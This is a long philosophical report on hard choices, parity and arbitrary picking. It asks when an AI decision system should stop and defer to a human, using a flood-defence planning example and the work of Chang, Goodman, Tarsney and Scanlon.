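The alternative to committing is drifting, which means choosing an option intentionally without putting yourself behind any feature of it. For example, you might go to law school because it is the easiest path or will please your parents. Chang counts drifting as rational because it doesn't go against any of your given reasons, but she told an Oxford student newspaper that it "would be a shame" (Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, 2026).

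Suppose the flood officer has considered everything and finds plans A and B on a par. If she commits to making sure some families are safe, she gains a reason to choose plan A that she lacked when the AI asked her. If she names plan A because it comes first on the list, she has drifted, and the AI has no new reason to take into account.

### Chang's proposal for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed building AI that starts out unsure of its goals and learns them by watching people. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), Chang calls this ingenious but thinks it wrongly treats the problem as one of missing knowledge. If we create some of our values by choosing, the AI can't discover them before we choose. Watching our behaviour afterwards won't show exactly what we committed to either, because a commitment is internal.

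Chang's own proposal appears in *Human in the Loop!* (2024). Engineers already keep people "in the loop" by letting them launch a weapon, veto a machine's decision or set the weights it uses. Chang wants machines that recognise when options are on a par, then stop and wait for a person. She thinks it is inevitable and potentially useful that machines will make decisions for us, and her proposal concerns only the choices in which a person could create a reason.

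On Chang's view, a machine would still need to wait for people to commit, even if it could predict how they would. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she accepted in a February 2025 talk that such prediction was possible, but argued that the machine's values and ours will drift apart unless we actually commit. For example, a matchmaking program might correctly predict that you would commit to Harry, but until you do, you have none of the reasons that would come with that commitment.

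Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes, to build simplified versions of such a system. In recruitment, the software would flag candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee would say which values matter most. The committee's answer would also shape the algorithm's later decisions, which fits awkwardly with Chang's theory. If a commitment doesn't bind the person who made it, a committee's commitment to originality in March isn't an instruction for June, and the software would need to check with the committee whether it still holds.

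The software would also need a new kind of data. As Laitinen and Sahlgren point out in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022), parity isn't transitive. The sorbet is on a par with both the pie with cream and the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. A single score for each option can't represent this, so they expect designers would have to collect judgements about pairs. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, compared with only 100 single scores.

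### Goodman's hard limits

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Bryce Goodman draws the stronger conclusion that some choices are beyond AI however intelligent it becomes, including choices about its own design. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to one number. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so they can't represent options that are on a par.

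Goodman's example is fairness in hiring. Suppose an algorithm gives every candidate a score of 0.8 or 0.2. Of 100 men, 50 get the high score; of 100 women, 25 do. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would do the job well. But if the employer interviews only high scorers, it will interview 40 of the 50 good men (80%) and 20 of the 35 good women (57%). The algorithm is fair by one common definition, which requires scores to be equally accurate for both groups, and unfair by another, which requires good candidates to have an equal chance of an interview whatever their sex. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that conditions like these generally conflict. He thinks the competing definitions are on a par, so only people can settle which to use, by committing to one.

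The numbers show that the definitions of fairness conflict, but not that they are on a par. People who disagree about fairness may each think one definition is plainly better, and then none of them faces a hard choice in Chang's sense. The limit on mathematics is also narrower than Goodman suggests. One objective function can't represent parity, but a panel of functions that rank options differently, like the one Wang sketches, can at least leave two options unranked even after one of them is slightly improved. Wang's panel draws on a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, and Chang is sympathetic to Rabinowicz's earlier work on modelling parity. This leaves Goodman's claim that a machine can't make the commitment once it has found the hard choice.

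### When a coin toss is permissible

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang claims that a coin toss is always intrinsically permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never when options are on a par. "Intrinsically" means based only on how the options relate to each other, not on outside considerations such as saving time. She says a toss is permissible under uncertainty because we are choosing between two black boxes, under incomparability because the options lie outside rational choice, and under indeterminacy because we may sharpen a vague word like "better" whichever way we like.

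The claim about uncertainty is too broad. A doctor who doesn't know which of two drugs will harm a patient shouldn't toss a coin if they could find out with a phone call, or if one drug is more likely to be harmful. The comparison with black boxes works only when the chooser has no evidence favouring either option and no way of getting any.

The ban on tossing a coin under parity is harder to reconcile with Chang's earlier work. In 2017 she called drifting a rational response to parity because a drifter goes against no given reason. Someone who tosses a coin doesn't go against one either. She might reply that a coin toss treats the options as equal when they aren't, while a drifter at least chooses intentionally. But a person can toss a coin intentionally, knowing that the options aren't equal, and it is unclear why a drifter, who takes the path of least resistance, takes more account of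 the difference.

The ban on tossing a coin seems even stranger for small choices. Chang thinks choosing a toaster or a hairstyle can be a hard choice. Wang considers a coin toss entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and expects Chang to object even to that. Most travellers would probably agree with Wang. The ban is more persuasive for choices like that of Sartre's student, but the importance of the choice may explain why a coin toss seems wrong there better than parity does.

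The ban would also be hard for an AI to follow, because it would have to distinguish options that are on a par from options that are incomparable in Chang's sense or ranked only vaguely. The small-improvement test can show that two options are not equal, but it gives the same result in all three cases. An AI that had to halt when options were on a par, but could toss a coin in the other two cases, would need some other test, and might reasonably halt whenever the stakes were high.

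### Options left unranked by a weak rule

Two options can be unranked by stochastic dominance without being on a par. Parity depends on everything that matters to the choice, and dominance takes account of much less. In the earlier case of a guaranteed 99 homes against plan B, for example, the officer has an excellent given reason to take the 99. Her given reasons haven't run out, so on Chang's account she can't create a new one.

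A coin toss would be a mistake here too, but for the ordinary reason that it might select the worse plan. Chang permits coin tosses between incomparable options, but she means options that are incomparable in themselves, not options that a particular rule has failed to compare.

The two utility functions used earlier give a rough idea of how often a gap in the dominance rule is a hard choice. Of the 99 guarantees that dominance can't rank against plan B, the functions rank only 24 differently from each other. If these are the only reasonable functions, a system that treated every such gap as a hard choice would be wrong about three times in four.

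Even in the other 24 cases, parity is only one possibility. Plans A and B offer different chances of the same good, while Chang's central examples involve goods that differ in kind. Security and the hope of a greater rescue arguably differ in kind too, but the officer might simply be cautious and have a settled preference. Parity is more plausible when plan A would save the historic village and plan B would probably save more homes. An AI that wants to apply Chang's proposal would therefore have to ask the officer whether she already prefers one plan and, if she doesn't, whether she wants to commit to one.

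### Wang's version

Wang agrees with Chang that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but describes the process without will-based reasons. Resolving a choice means forming a preference through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. We do this by reconsidering our aims and reordering our priorities. If Sartre's student decides in this way to join the Free French, he has partly remade himself. Joining because of a coin toss would leave the choice unresolved, because he would have selected an option without forming a preference.

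This version is easier to accept because it doesn't require a theory of where reasons come from. It also covers more cases, since Wang doesn't require the options to be on a par. But it explains less. If the officer deliberates and comes to prefer plan A, Wang can say that her priorities have changed, while Chang can add that she now has a reason she lacked before.

Wang has four criticisms of how Chang and Goodman apply the theory to AI:

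- They don't say clearly which kind of AI they mean, and they ignore advanced language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain why.
- They don't explain why a machine must recognise hard choices, when we have long relied on ordinary software that can't.
- They define hard choices in terms of reasons, although current AI systems don't respond to reasons.
- They offer no constructive proposal.

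Chang's team is now building prototypes, which weakens the last criticism somewhat. The prototypes include both recruitment software and an app based on language models, which partly answers the first criticism. Chang offered something like a reply to the second in her interview with Cherwell. She compared AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Their choices may not be bad, but a child who always goes along with them never becomes the author of her own life. Old-fashioned software rarely made choices of that kind for anyone.

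The criticism about reasons may apply to Goodman, but it doesn't seem to apply to Chang's proposal. The machine only has to detect that a choice is probably hard and stop, much as a smoke alarm works without understanding fire. Only the person who then commits has to respond to reasons. Detecting hard choices may still be very difficult, as Wang argues, but that is an engineering problem.

### Help with a commitment

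An AI that can't commit for someone may still help them commit. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes two ways. Suppose you find careers in medicine and philosophy on a par. Talking to a language model might lead you to realise that you want to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Or the model might produce a sentence about pursuing truth regardless of its practical use, and you might recognise this as what you want to stand for.

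One objection to the second way is that the AI has then written part of your commitment. Villiger answers that a model's text isn't a reason until a person identifies it as one and adopts it, much as a patient can make a doctor's suggestion her own. Asking the model which career to choose and doing what it says would not be a commitment. Villiger adds that a person who only wants to drift can use the model as a coin toss.

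This reply works best if the AI is even-handed. If the flood AI wrote three moving paragraphs about the families plan A would certainly protect and one dry sentence about plan B, the officer might sincerely adopt a reason that the AI had in effect selected for her. Much weaker influences swayed the bail judges Albright studied. A system designed to help with commitments should therefore make the best case for each option, or let the person speak first.

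### Whether willing can create a reason

If the officer has a reason to commit to the certainty of plan A rather than to the larger rescue that plan B might bring, then her reasons had not run out and she didn't need to commit. If she has no such reason, her commitment seems arbitrary, and it is hard to see how an arbitrary act could make plan A the one she has most reason to choose.

Chang accepts that no further reason dictates the commitment. She thinks this makes it free, because if all our reasons came from outside us, being rational would consist of discovering and obeying them. In *Hard Choices* she compares making a commitment with stipulating what a word will mean. A stipulation doesn't need a prior fact to make it correct, and the act of stipulating presupposes that it can succeed. She argues that willing something to be a reason also presupposes that it can succeed. She also finds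 it implausible that some principle independent of the will gives us a reason whenever we commit. So if commitments change our reasons, they must themselves be the source of new ones.

But that conclusion is conditional. An activity can presuppose that it will work and still fail, as casting a spell does. Stipulating a word's meaning works because meaning depends on how people decide to use the word, but it is disputed whether reasons depend on us in a similar way. Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious, and argues that norms, principles, interests and values can't adequately explain it.

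Chang's objection to Raz could also be raised against her own view. She accused him of counting the desire for the pear twice, yet someone who commits to the financial security of being a lawyer counts that security once as a given reason and again as a will-based one. Chang can answer that these are two reasons because they have different sources. But this answer depends on her theory that the will is a source of reasons, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that theory. Wang's version avoids the problem by claiming only that the officer's preference has changed.

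### Whether an official can commit for others

If you commit to a legal career, you are the one who has to live it. The flood officer, however, chooses for a whole town, and the people whose homes plan A leaves unprotected may not share her commitment to certainty. Chang has written that government policies can be on a par, and ethicists at the University of Oxford apply her idea to medical decisions that involve doctors, patients and parents. But a commitment gives a reason to the person who makes it, and it isn't obvious why the officer's commitment should give the residents a reason to accept the risk.

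Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), note that Chang developed parity for a single agent or authority, and they reinterpret it for settings with many stakeholders. Hard choices then become political, with the parties debating the choice and competing for power over how to resolve it. Laitinen and Sahlgren ask which humans would be entitled to make a commitment that an AI acts on. They doubt that designers are, because designers who build in their own priorities exercise power over other people's choices, much like someone who builds a faulty voting machine. Settling the matter in advance also wouldn't work for long, because a robot programmed to prefer P to R may soon have to choose between P and a slightly improved R.

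A defender of Chang could reply that groups commit too. A council can debate the plans and resolve that the town will stand for leaving nobody to chance, and a meeting's decision can give its members reasons they didn't have before. The officer could then commit on the town's behalf if the council had authorised her to. This is probably the best reply, but a defender who makes it has to give up the idea that a commitment needs nobody else's recognition. The residents' reason to go along with plan A would come from the council's authority, and they would have that reason even if the officer had privately drifted.

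### Whether anyone can tell a commitment from a pick

Suppose the officer names plan A and says nothing more. She may have preferred it all along, deliberated until she preferred it, or picked it arbitrarily. Wang points out that these possibilities look the same in data on people's choices, which is a serious problem for training AI on such data.

Observing a person's choices over time helps only a little in telling whether she has committed to an option. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If she commits to tennis, she will choose it again next time, as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis, she may play football next week, as if she were indifferent. Repeated choices might therefore distinguish commitment from drifting, but not from an earlier preference. Even the first distinction is unreliable, because a person can withdraw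 a commitment at any moment or drift into the same sport every week out of habit.

Chang can reply that a commitment may be real even if nobody else can observe it, and that the AI can ask the person about it. The app her team is developing takes people through the values at stake and then elicits possible commitments from them. But a person who has picked at random can also give a reason when asked, and may sincerely believe it. Later experiments show that people's preferences can also shift after a choice they made without any commitment. The officer's report that she has committed herself to plan A is therefore some evidence that she has, but an AI that hears only "plan A" has no more evidence of a commitment than of an arbitrary pick.

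## The view that the human choice is an arbitrary pick

The flood officer may have named plan A for no particular reason. "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, treats such selections as a normal part of rational life. It distinguishes choosing, where a difference in our preferences determines what we take, from picking, where our preferences are symmetrical and we take something anyway. Their model example was the supermarket shelf, as Champagne notes in *Don't Be an Ass* (2015). A shopper facing twenty identical cans of soup has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one.

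Philosophers had worried about such cases for centuries. In the best-known version, Buridan's ass stands hungry between two equally attractive bales of hay. Before Buridan, al-Ghazali imagined a man between two equally tempting dates and concluded that people must have a capacity to tell similar things apart. Leibniz denied that anyone ever acts without a prevailing reason, even if that reason is a perception too faint to notice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, is more relaxed about picking. He thinks we do it constantly, sometimes even in the voting booth, because it is easier than choosing, and that it can make sense for government officials to do it too.

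If the officer picked arbitrarily, her answer reveals no value that the rule left out and creates no new reason, though it may still have a cause. Champagne discusses Jon Elster's suggestion that something like visual prominence determines which option we pick, and objects that this would turn picking into choosing. That objection seems too strict, since a shopper who reaches for the nearest can hasn't judged it to be better. If officers tend to name whichever plan comes first on the screen, an AI could mistake the resulting pattern for caution.

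Such habits don't affect a coin toss. The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries on similar grounds, because a lottery keeps out all reasons, including bad ones such as favouritism. A person who picks can't assure others, or even be sure herself, that no reason influenced her.

### From equal options to incomparable ones

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser defined picking for cases where a person is indifferent between the options. Champagne mentions Mark Balaguer's contrast between choosing from two identical cans of soup and making a "torn" decision between things that differ, such as soup and a banana. Champagne considers the contrast needless because, if a person desires both options equally, it makes no difference what they are. That reasoning is fair for ties, but plans A and B are not tied under the dominance rule, and picking between incomparable options has consequences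 that picking between equal ones doesn't.

When two options are equally good, any improvement to one settles the choice. If a shop takes a penny off one of two equally good cans, the shopper should buy that one. But if plans A and B are incomparable, protecting one more home under plan A doesn't settle the choice between them. Someone choosing between incomparable options may therefore still have to pick after one of them improves, even by a lot. She also can't tell herself that the option she gave up was exactly as good as the one she took.

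A series of picks can even leave the officer worse off. Suppose the town already has approval for plan A+, which is certain to protect 41 homes. A contractor offers to replace it with plan B. The dominance rule ranks neither plan above the other, so she tosses a coin. If she ends up with B, the contractor offers to replace that with plan A, which protects 40 homes, and she tosses again. Although each toss is between two undominated options, she has a one in four chance of finishing with A, which A+ dominates. This can't happen with ties, because if A+ were equal to B and B were equal to A, then A+ and A would be equal too.

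The economist Eric Danan has contrasted choosing at random with selecting deliberately when a person has no preference. In this example, selecting by a fixed rule avoids the loss. If the officer always takes the more certain plan, she keeps A+, and if she always takes the bolder plan, she swaps A+ for B and keeps B. Either rule may be arbitrary, but an observer could not distinguish an officer who follows it consistently from one who has a preference.

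### Tarsney's theory of rational choice

Tarsney defends the claim that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available alternative dominates it. This is much stronger than requiring people to reject dominated options, and he calls it "radically revisionary." The only earlier advocate he knows of is Manski, in 2011. On this theory, once an AI has removed the dominated plans, rationality requires nothing more, and a person may choose any of the plans that remain.

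This conclusion depends on Tarsney's assumption that each payoff includes everything that counts for or against an outcome. For example, if you would rather win nothing with a Heads ticket than with a Tails ticket, that difference belongs in the payoffs. So if the village's history matters, a proper description of plan A already includes it. The flood AI counts only homes, so its list of undominated plans is complete in Tarsney's sense only if nothing else matters.

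Even with a full description, the theory seems to permit too much. Suppose you must choose between a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 51% chance of saving 10. Neither option dominates, because the second is slightly more likely to save someone. Tarsney agrees that a complete theory should tell us to try to save the 1,000. Sempere's *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it "absurd" to leave such pairs unranked, and would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail.

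The usual axioms of expected utility also have this gap. Tarsney points out that a person can satisfy them while preferring either of two options, as long as neither dominates the other. But the axioms require a single utility function to fit all of a person's preferences. Tarsney's theory doesn't require today's selection to fit yesterday's, so it accommodates picking more naturally.

### Background uncertainty

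Tarsney's answer to the problem of the 1,000 lives starts from the fact that a decision affects only part of what a person cares about. A young woman choosing a pension fund cares about her total wealth at retirement, which also depends on her other assets. Her uncertainty about their future value is what Tarsney calls background uncertainty, provided that their value doesn't depend on which fund she chooses or how well it performs. People who care about the total amount of good in the world have a great deal of background uncertainty.

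Background uncertainty can make one option dominate another. In an earlier version of the argument, Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Neither option dominates. Then he learns that a box will add or subtract a random number of years, often thousands. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble now dominates because it gives him a better chance of reaching 100 or any other total.

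Tarsney considers two gambles with lives. The first has a 0.5 probability of killing one person and a probability p of saving two, and otherwise changes nothing. The alternative is to do nothing. He assumes that the background total follows a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak, and is 95% likely to fall within 500 lives of its middle value.

Take any total x as a threshold. The gamble lifts the total over the threshold if it saves two lives and the background was less than two short. It drags the total below the threshold if it costs a life and the background had less than one to spare. So the gamble dominates doing nothing if, for every x,

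p × [B(x) − B(x − 2)] > 0.5 × [B(x + 1) − B(x)],

where B(x) is the probability that the background total is no more than x.

If the curve were flat, the first bracket would be twice the second and the condition would be p > 0.25, which is also the threshold above which the gamble saves lives on average. The real curve rises towards its peak, so when x is below the peak, totals just above x are slightly more likely than totals just below it. This counts against the gamble, so p has to exceed about 0.25226.

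The second gamble is the same except that it saves 2,000 lives if it succeeds. Its expected value is positive when p is above 0.00025, but it dominates only when p is above about 0.0030, or roughly twelve times as high.

Reversing the same inequality gives the probabilities below which doing nothing dominates. These lower limits are this report's own calculation. They come from the part of the curve past its peak, where the comparison is most favourable to the gamble.

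| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Doing nothing dominates below | Expected value is positive above | The gamble dominates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2478 | 0.25 | 0.25226 |
| 2,000 | about 0.00000002 (2 in 100 million) | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

Dominance leaves almost nothing undecided in the first case, but in the second the upper limit is about 160,000 times the lower one. With this background, the ratio between the limits is e^((g + 1)/166.9), where g is the number of lives the gamble might save. The ratio therefore grows exponentially with g, from about 1.8 for a gain of 100 to about 20 for a gain of 500. A wider background brings the limits closer together. If the background were a thousand times as spread out, the two limits for a gain of 2,000 would be within about 1% of each other.

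### The choices that remain unranked

Background uncertainty also changes the flood example. Suppose the officer cares about how many homes the town will have in fifty years, a total that fires and new building will change whichever plan she chooses. If that total has the same spread as Tarsney's background, measured in homes, plan B dominates plan A. By the same method, a 95% range wider than about 364 homes either side would be enough. This background uncertainty narrows the range of guarantees that are incomparable with plan B from 1–99 homes to 43–57. Choosing the certain 40 would then be a mistake, because plan B would give the town a better chance of reaching any given total.

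She could reply that her job is to protect homes from this flood, so the number of homes built elsewhere in town is irrelevant. Tarsney thinks his results extend at least partly to people who care only about a village or a nation, but the results apply only if the background matters to the person choosing. A designer therefore affects how often the AI must defer by deciding what its payoffs include.

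Where Tarsney's assumptions hold, two sorts of choice remain unranked. In the first, the options are nearly tied in expected value, as with 50 guaranteed homes and plan B, so picking arbitrarily loses little expected value on average. The second involves long shots with extreme stakes, such as Tarsney's choice between saving 10 lives for certain and a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe that would rule out an astronomical number of future lives. If the middle half of the background distribution spans a billion lives, the long shot can't dominate when its probability is below roughly 1 in 100 million, however many lives are at stake. The certain option can't dominate either, as long as the long shot has the higher expected value.

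Tarsney counts this as an advantage. Expected value can require us to give up a good chance of saving many people for a minuscule chance of saving vastly more, and he thinks this should be optional. But even if a government may reasonably choose either option, it doesn't follow that it may as well toss a coin. If p is just under 0.0030 in the second gamble, taking it would save about 5.5 lives on average, yet under the theory the government may still refuse for no reason. Since the wide gaps are at the extremes, the theory allows an arbitrary pick mainly in the cases where people would most want a reason.

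Readers can accept the thresholds without accepting the advice. Christian Tarsney of the University of Toronto later published the argument about background uncertainty in the journal *Noûs* as "Expected Value, to a Point", which presents its results as compatible with maximising the expectation of some increasing function of moral value. On that view, a person facing a long shot still needs a consistent attitude to risk, and an AI could try to learn it. Tarsney may still hold the stronger theory, since his CV from about 2022 lists a separate paper on dominance as the criterion of rational choice.

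### Permissible preferences

Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz understand permission differently, starting with the set of all preference orderings that a person could permissibly have. One option is better than another if every ordering in the set ranks it higher, and the two are equal if every ordering ranks them equally. If it is permissible to prefer either one, the options are incomparable. The model also allows degrees, because one option can come close to being better if most of the permissible orderings rank it higher. For instance, if every exponent from 0 to 1 in the earlier flood model is permissible and all count equally, plan A ranks above plan B for about 76% of them.

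Suppose the officer has one of these preferences and names plan A because of it. By Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition, she has chosen, because her preference determined which plan she took. A critic could say that the arbitrariness has only moved from the plan to the preference, since she had no reason to hold that preference instead of its rival. On this view, she picked a preference and then chose a plan.

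The critic may be right about where her preference came from, but whether she prefers plan A or merely picked it still matters for what the AI should do. If she merely picked plan A, she might as easily have picked plan B, and she could do so tomorrow. A preference, even an arbitrary one, should carry over to similar choices. It also gives her something to lose if the AI tosses a coin, because half the time the AI would build the plan she likes less. Likewise, a waiter isn't entitled to choose a customer's dinner at random just because the customer may order any dish on the menu.

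Tarsney's theory determines which options a rational person may take. It doesn't follow that she has no preference among them, or that satisfying her preference has no value. Her choice is a mere pick only if the options are undominated and she also lacks a preference. This seriously weakens the argument from the theory to the view that the person has nothing to add.

### Sartre's student

Sartre's student seems to meet both conditions, but a coin toss looks like the wrong way for him to decide between his mother and the Free French. Wang says arbitrary picking often seems "unfitting" in such a case, where the student is under pressure to deliberate until he has a preference. The objection is weak for small choices, such as where to go on holiday.

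A defender of picking can accept that the student should deliberate first. He may discover a preference, and a coin toss can help. If the coin sends him to war and he is disappointed, he has learned that he would rather stay. The difficult case is when he has thought for weeks, still prefers neither option and has to answer by morning. If he simply names one, he has no more reason to choose it over the other than if he had tossed a coin. If he tosses the coin and it sends him to war, he still has a reason to go, and he can truthfully tell his mother that he is going because France needs him. He can't tell her why that outweighed her need, but he couldn't have told her without the coin either.

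This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't explain away the discomfort. The student will have to live as the person this decision makes him, and flipping a coin doesn't help him become that person. Wang, in an account of deliberation, and Chang, in an account of commitment, both try to describe what he could do instead.

Ullmann-Margalit didn't extend picking this far. In *Opting*, she argues that standard decision theory suits decisions of middling size, and that very small decisions and very big ones, which transform the person who makes them, each need separate treatment. In *Difficult Choices* (2007), she again lists picking separately from big decisions, dilemmas and choices with several dimensions. The student's choice could go under any of the last three headings. Her distinction between picking and choosing therefore gives little support to the claim that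 every unranked choice is a pick.

Tarsney's later work suggests that one could instead deny that the student's options are incomparable. "A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness", written with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears, rests on two principles. The first is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better than another if it gives everyone a better prospect.

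The two principles conflict if lives can be incomparable. Suppose a soldier's life and a carer's life are incomparable, and remain so if either improves slightly. Now consider two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, two people both get slightly improved soldiers' lives or both get slightly improved carers' lives. In the second, one person gets an ordinary soldier's life and the other gets an ordinary carer's life, and the coin decides who gets which. Each person has a better prospect in the first lottery. But if we compare any outcome of the first with any outcome of the second, one of the two people has a soldier's life in one outcome and a carer's life in the other, so no outcome of the first lottery seems better than any outcome of the second.

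Tarsney and his co-authors conclude that many supposed cases of incomparability aren't real. If the student's case is one of them, his options are equally good or one is better, and he may not know which. Someone who is sure that the student's options are incomparable could instead reject one of the principles.

### What the view implies for deferral

If the officer can only pick, a random device would do as well and would cost less. It works instantly and at any hour, and it isn't swayed by the order of the plans on a screen. On this view, it is pointless to interrupt a busy official so that she can do what a random number generator does better. (Her answer might still matter because someone has to be accountable for the plan, but that is a reason of a different kind.)

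The AI usually won't know whether she can only pick. Let q be the probability that she has a preference, L the loss if she gets the plan she likes less, and c the cost of asking her. A fair coin gives her the wrong plan half the time, so asking is worthwhile when

q × L ÷ 2 > c.

If there is an even chance that the officer has a preference, and the wrong plan would be as bad to her as losing 10 homes, tossing a coin does the equivalent of losing 2.5 homes on average. A phone call is a much smaller burden than that. A car that must swerve left or right within a second should not ask, because c is enormous. For a choice between two toasters, L is so small that asking is hardly worth it. The AI can also ask the officer first whether she has a preference, and toss the coin only if she says no.

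Tossing a coin is also a poor policy for repeated long shots. In Nick Bostrom's example of Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. Tarsney's theory permits you to refuse, however much he promises, if you think he is sufficiently unlikely to pay. A person who always refuses keeps her wallet, but an AI that tossed a fair coin at each request would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still having it after ten requests. It would do better to give the same permissible answer every time. Someone has to choose that answer, but only once, and if the view is right, it doesn't matter whether the officer or the AI does so.

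## The view that the human choice supplies authority

On the fourth view, it matters that the flood officer answers even if her answer is a pick. Suppose she tells the AI that she has no preference between the plans and will name whichever one comes to mind. Her answer will reveal no values and create no reason, so in those respects a random number generator would do just as well. Someone who holds the authority view still wants the AI to wait for her, perhaps because the decision is hers to make, just as a homeowner can paint her front door any colour without explaining herself. Or the town may need a person who is accountable for the plan afterwards.

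These reasons don't always apply together. The homeowner has the right to choose the colour of her door but doesn't have to answer to anyone for it, while an insurer has to pay for accidents in which it had no say.

### Scanlon's reasons for wanting a choice

In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an account of why people want decisions to be up to them. He restated it in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013). He describes three kinds of reason and says there may be others.

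Some reasons for wanting to choose are instrumental. A diner usually wants to order his own meal because he is then more likely to get one he enjoys. Ordering for himself is less useful if he is drunk or can't read the menu, or if a friend who knows the cuisine might order better for him. In the flood case, the first view describes this instrumental value. It shrinks as the AI learns the officer's preferences, and it is zero if she has none, so it can't support the authority view.

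Other reasons are representational. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself because a present he chose expresses his feelings and the attention he has paid, even though she would be more likely to get something she liked if she chose it. Likewise, a town might want its flood defences to express what its people care about. But a pick doesn't express feelings or concerns, so an officer who names the first plan that comes to mind doesn't provide this value either.

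Representational value can be negative. Scanlon mentions Sophie, the mother who had to choose which of her children would live. It would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because then the result could not have seemed to show that she loved one child more. If the officer's parents live in one of the 40 homes that plan A would protect, she has a similar but weaker reason to want someone else to decide.

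Scanlon's third kind of reason is symbolic. When people normally make a decision for themselves, taking it away from someone marks them as less than competent, which is why teenagers feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes. *The concise argument*, an editorial in the Journal of Medical Ethics, describes how Tom Walker applies this idea to healthcare. A patient may not care which of two very similar antibiotics she takes, but still mind if nobody offers her the choice. Similarly, if towns normally choose their own flood defences, an AI that picked a plan without asking would treat this town as unfit to choose.

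Symbolic value fits the authority view best, because it gives the AI a reason to ask even when the AI will learn nothing from the answer. But symbolic value depends on custom. If most towns let software settle such choices, a town that did the same would not lose standing.

It also supports the residents more than the officer. Scanlon notes that in moral argument people normally give great weight to choosing their own clothes and companions, and much less to choosing how others live, so the officer's interest in making the decision herself counts for little. The residents can say that the plan affects their homes, and on Scanlon's theory an institution is legitimate only if it can be justified to each person it affects on grounds that person could not reasonably reject.

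### Having a choice without making one

Scanlon also distinguishes making a choice from having one. Suppose a gym that is closing tells its members it will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. One member means to collect his racquet but forgets. He never decided to give it up, but he has no complaint against the gym, because he had the chance to keep it. In Scanlon's view, having had the choice under good enough conditions is what matters, even in most cases where the person did choose.

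The forgetful gym member loses his own racquet, but if an officer picks carelessly, other people may lose their homes. Her freedom to name the other plan does not justify that loss to them, or give her pick the authority of a careful decision. They would need to have had a choice themselves, perhaps through a vote or a public consultation.

Even that might not be enough. Scanlon asks whether the opportunity to choose gave people as much protection as they could reasonably demand, and a notice in the library a week before the meeting would not give them that much. Alex Voorhoeve, who examines Scanlon's theory critically, cites studies in which people gave priority to reducing harms that the victims could not have avoided by choosing well. A family that can't afford to leave the flood plain faces that kind of harm even if the town sends it leaflets.

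### Answering for a random choice

In his lectures, Scanlon explains accountability as being open to a demand for reasons. It makes sense to demand that someone justify how she treats you, but not how tall she is. Someone who chooses by coin toss seems to have no answer to such a demand, which helps explain Wang's point that random picks weaken accountability.

Wang argues that if we should hold some AI agents accountable for hard choices, those agents must be able to resolve the choices instead of picking at random. Wang calls this a big "if", since most philosophers seem sceptical that AI can be accountable at all. Someone who shares that scepticism can conclude instead that a person should decide, because the machine can't answer for the result.

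But nothing in the officer's values explains her own pick of plan A over plan B either. If a resident asks about it, she can still explain why she considered only these two plans and why she was willing to leave the matter to chance. "Neither plan dominated the other, I had no preference and I had no time to consult anyone" is a respectable answer.

A council that had told the AI to toss a coin in such cases could give much the same answer. So someone is still accountable for a random choice if a person with the right to do so decided to use chance. Accountability is missing when nobody made that decision, for example because a programmer left a default setting in the code. The need for accountability is therefore a stronger argument for human authority over the procedure than over every choice it produces.

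### Whose choice it is

A traveller who asks an AI to book a holiday both uses the system and lives with the result. In the flood case, the officer uses the system, the town council operates it, a software firm designed it and the residents bear the consequences.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz treat hard choices as political and argue that the people affected should take part in making them. They say developers have a duty to mediate conflicts between communities, and they call for channels through which people can dissent while a system is being designed, trained and used.

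Their main example is Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested it with arrest photos, it falsely matched some members of Congress, and 40% of those misidentified were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a high-risk task. Lowering the threshold produces more true matches but also more false ones, so somebody has to decide how to trade them off. Amazon recommends a setting and its customer selects one, but the people the system might misidentify have no say.

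Dobbe and his co-authors also mention residents of Phoenix who complained that Waymo never asked whether they wanted to be part of its test of driverless cars. Such complaints are reasonable even if the cars are safe, because they are about who decided.

But people who take part in the choice may not judge the options on their merits. Suppose the 40 homes in plan A are among the 100 in plan B. Plan A makes those 40 households safe and leaves the other 60 unprotected, while plan B gives all 100 an even chance of being safe. If every household votes for whichever plan is better for its own home, plan B wins by 60 votes to 40, however cautious the voters are. Their votes depend only on where they live, so the result doesn't show how much risk they think the town should take.

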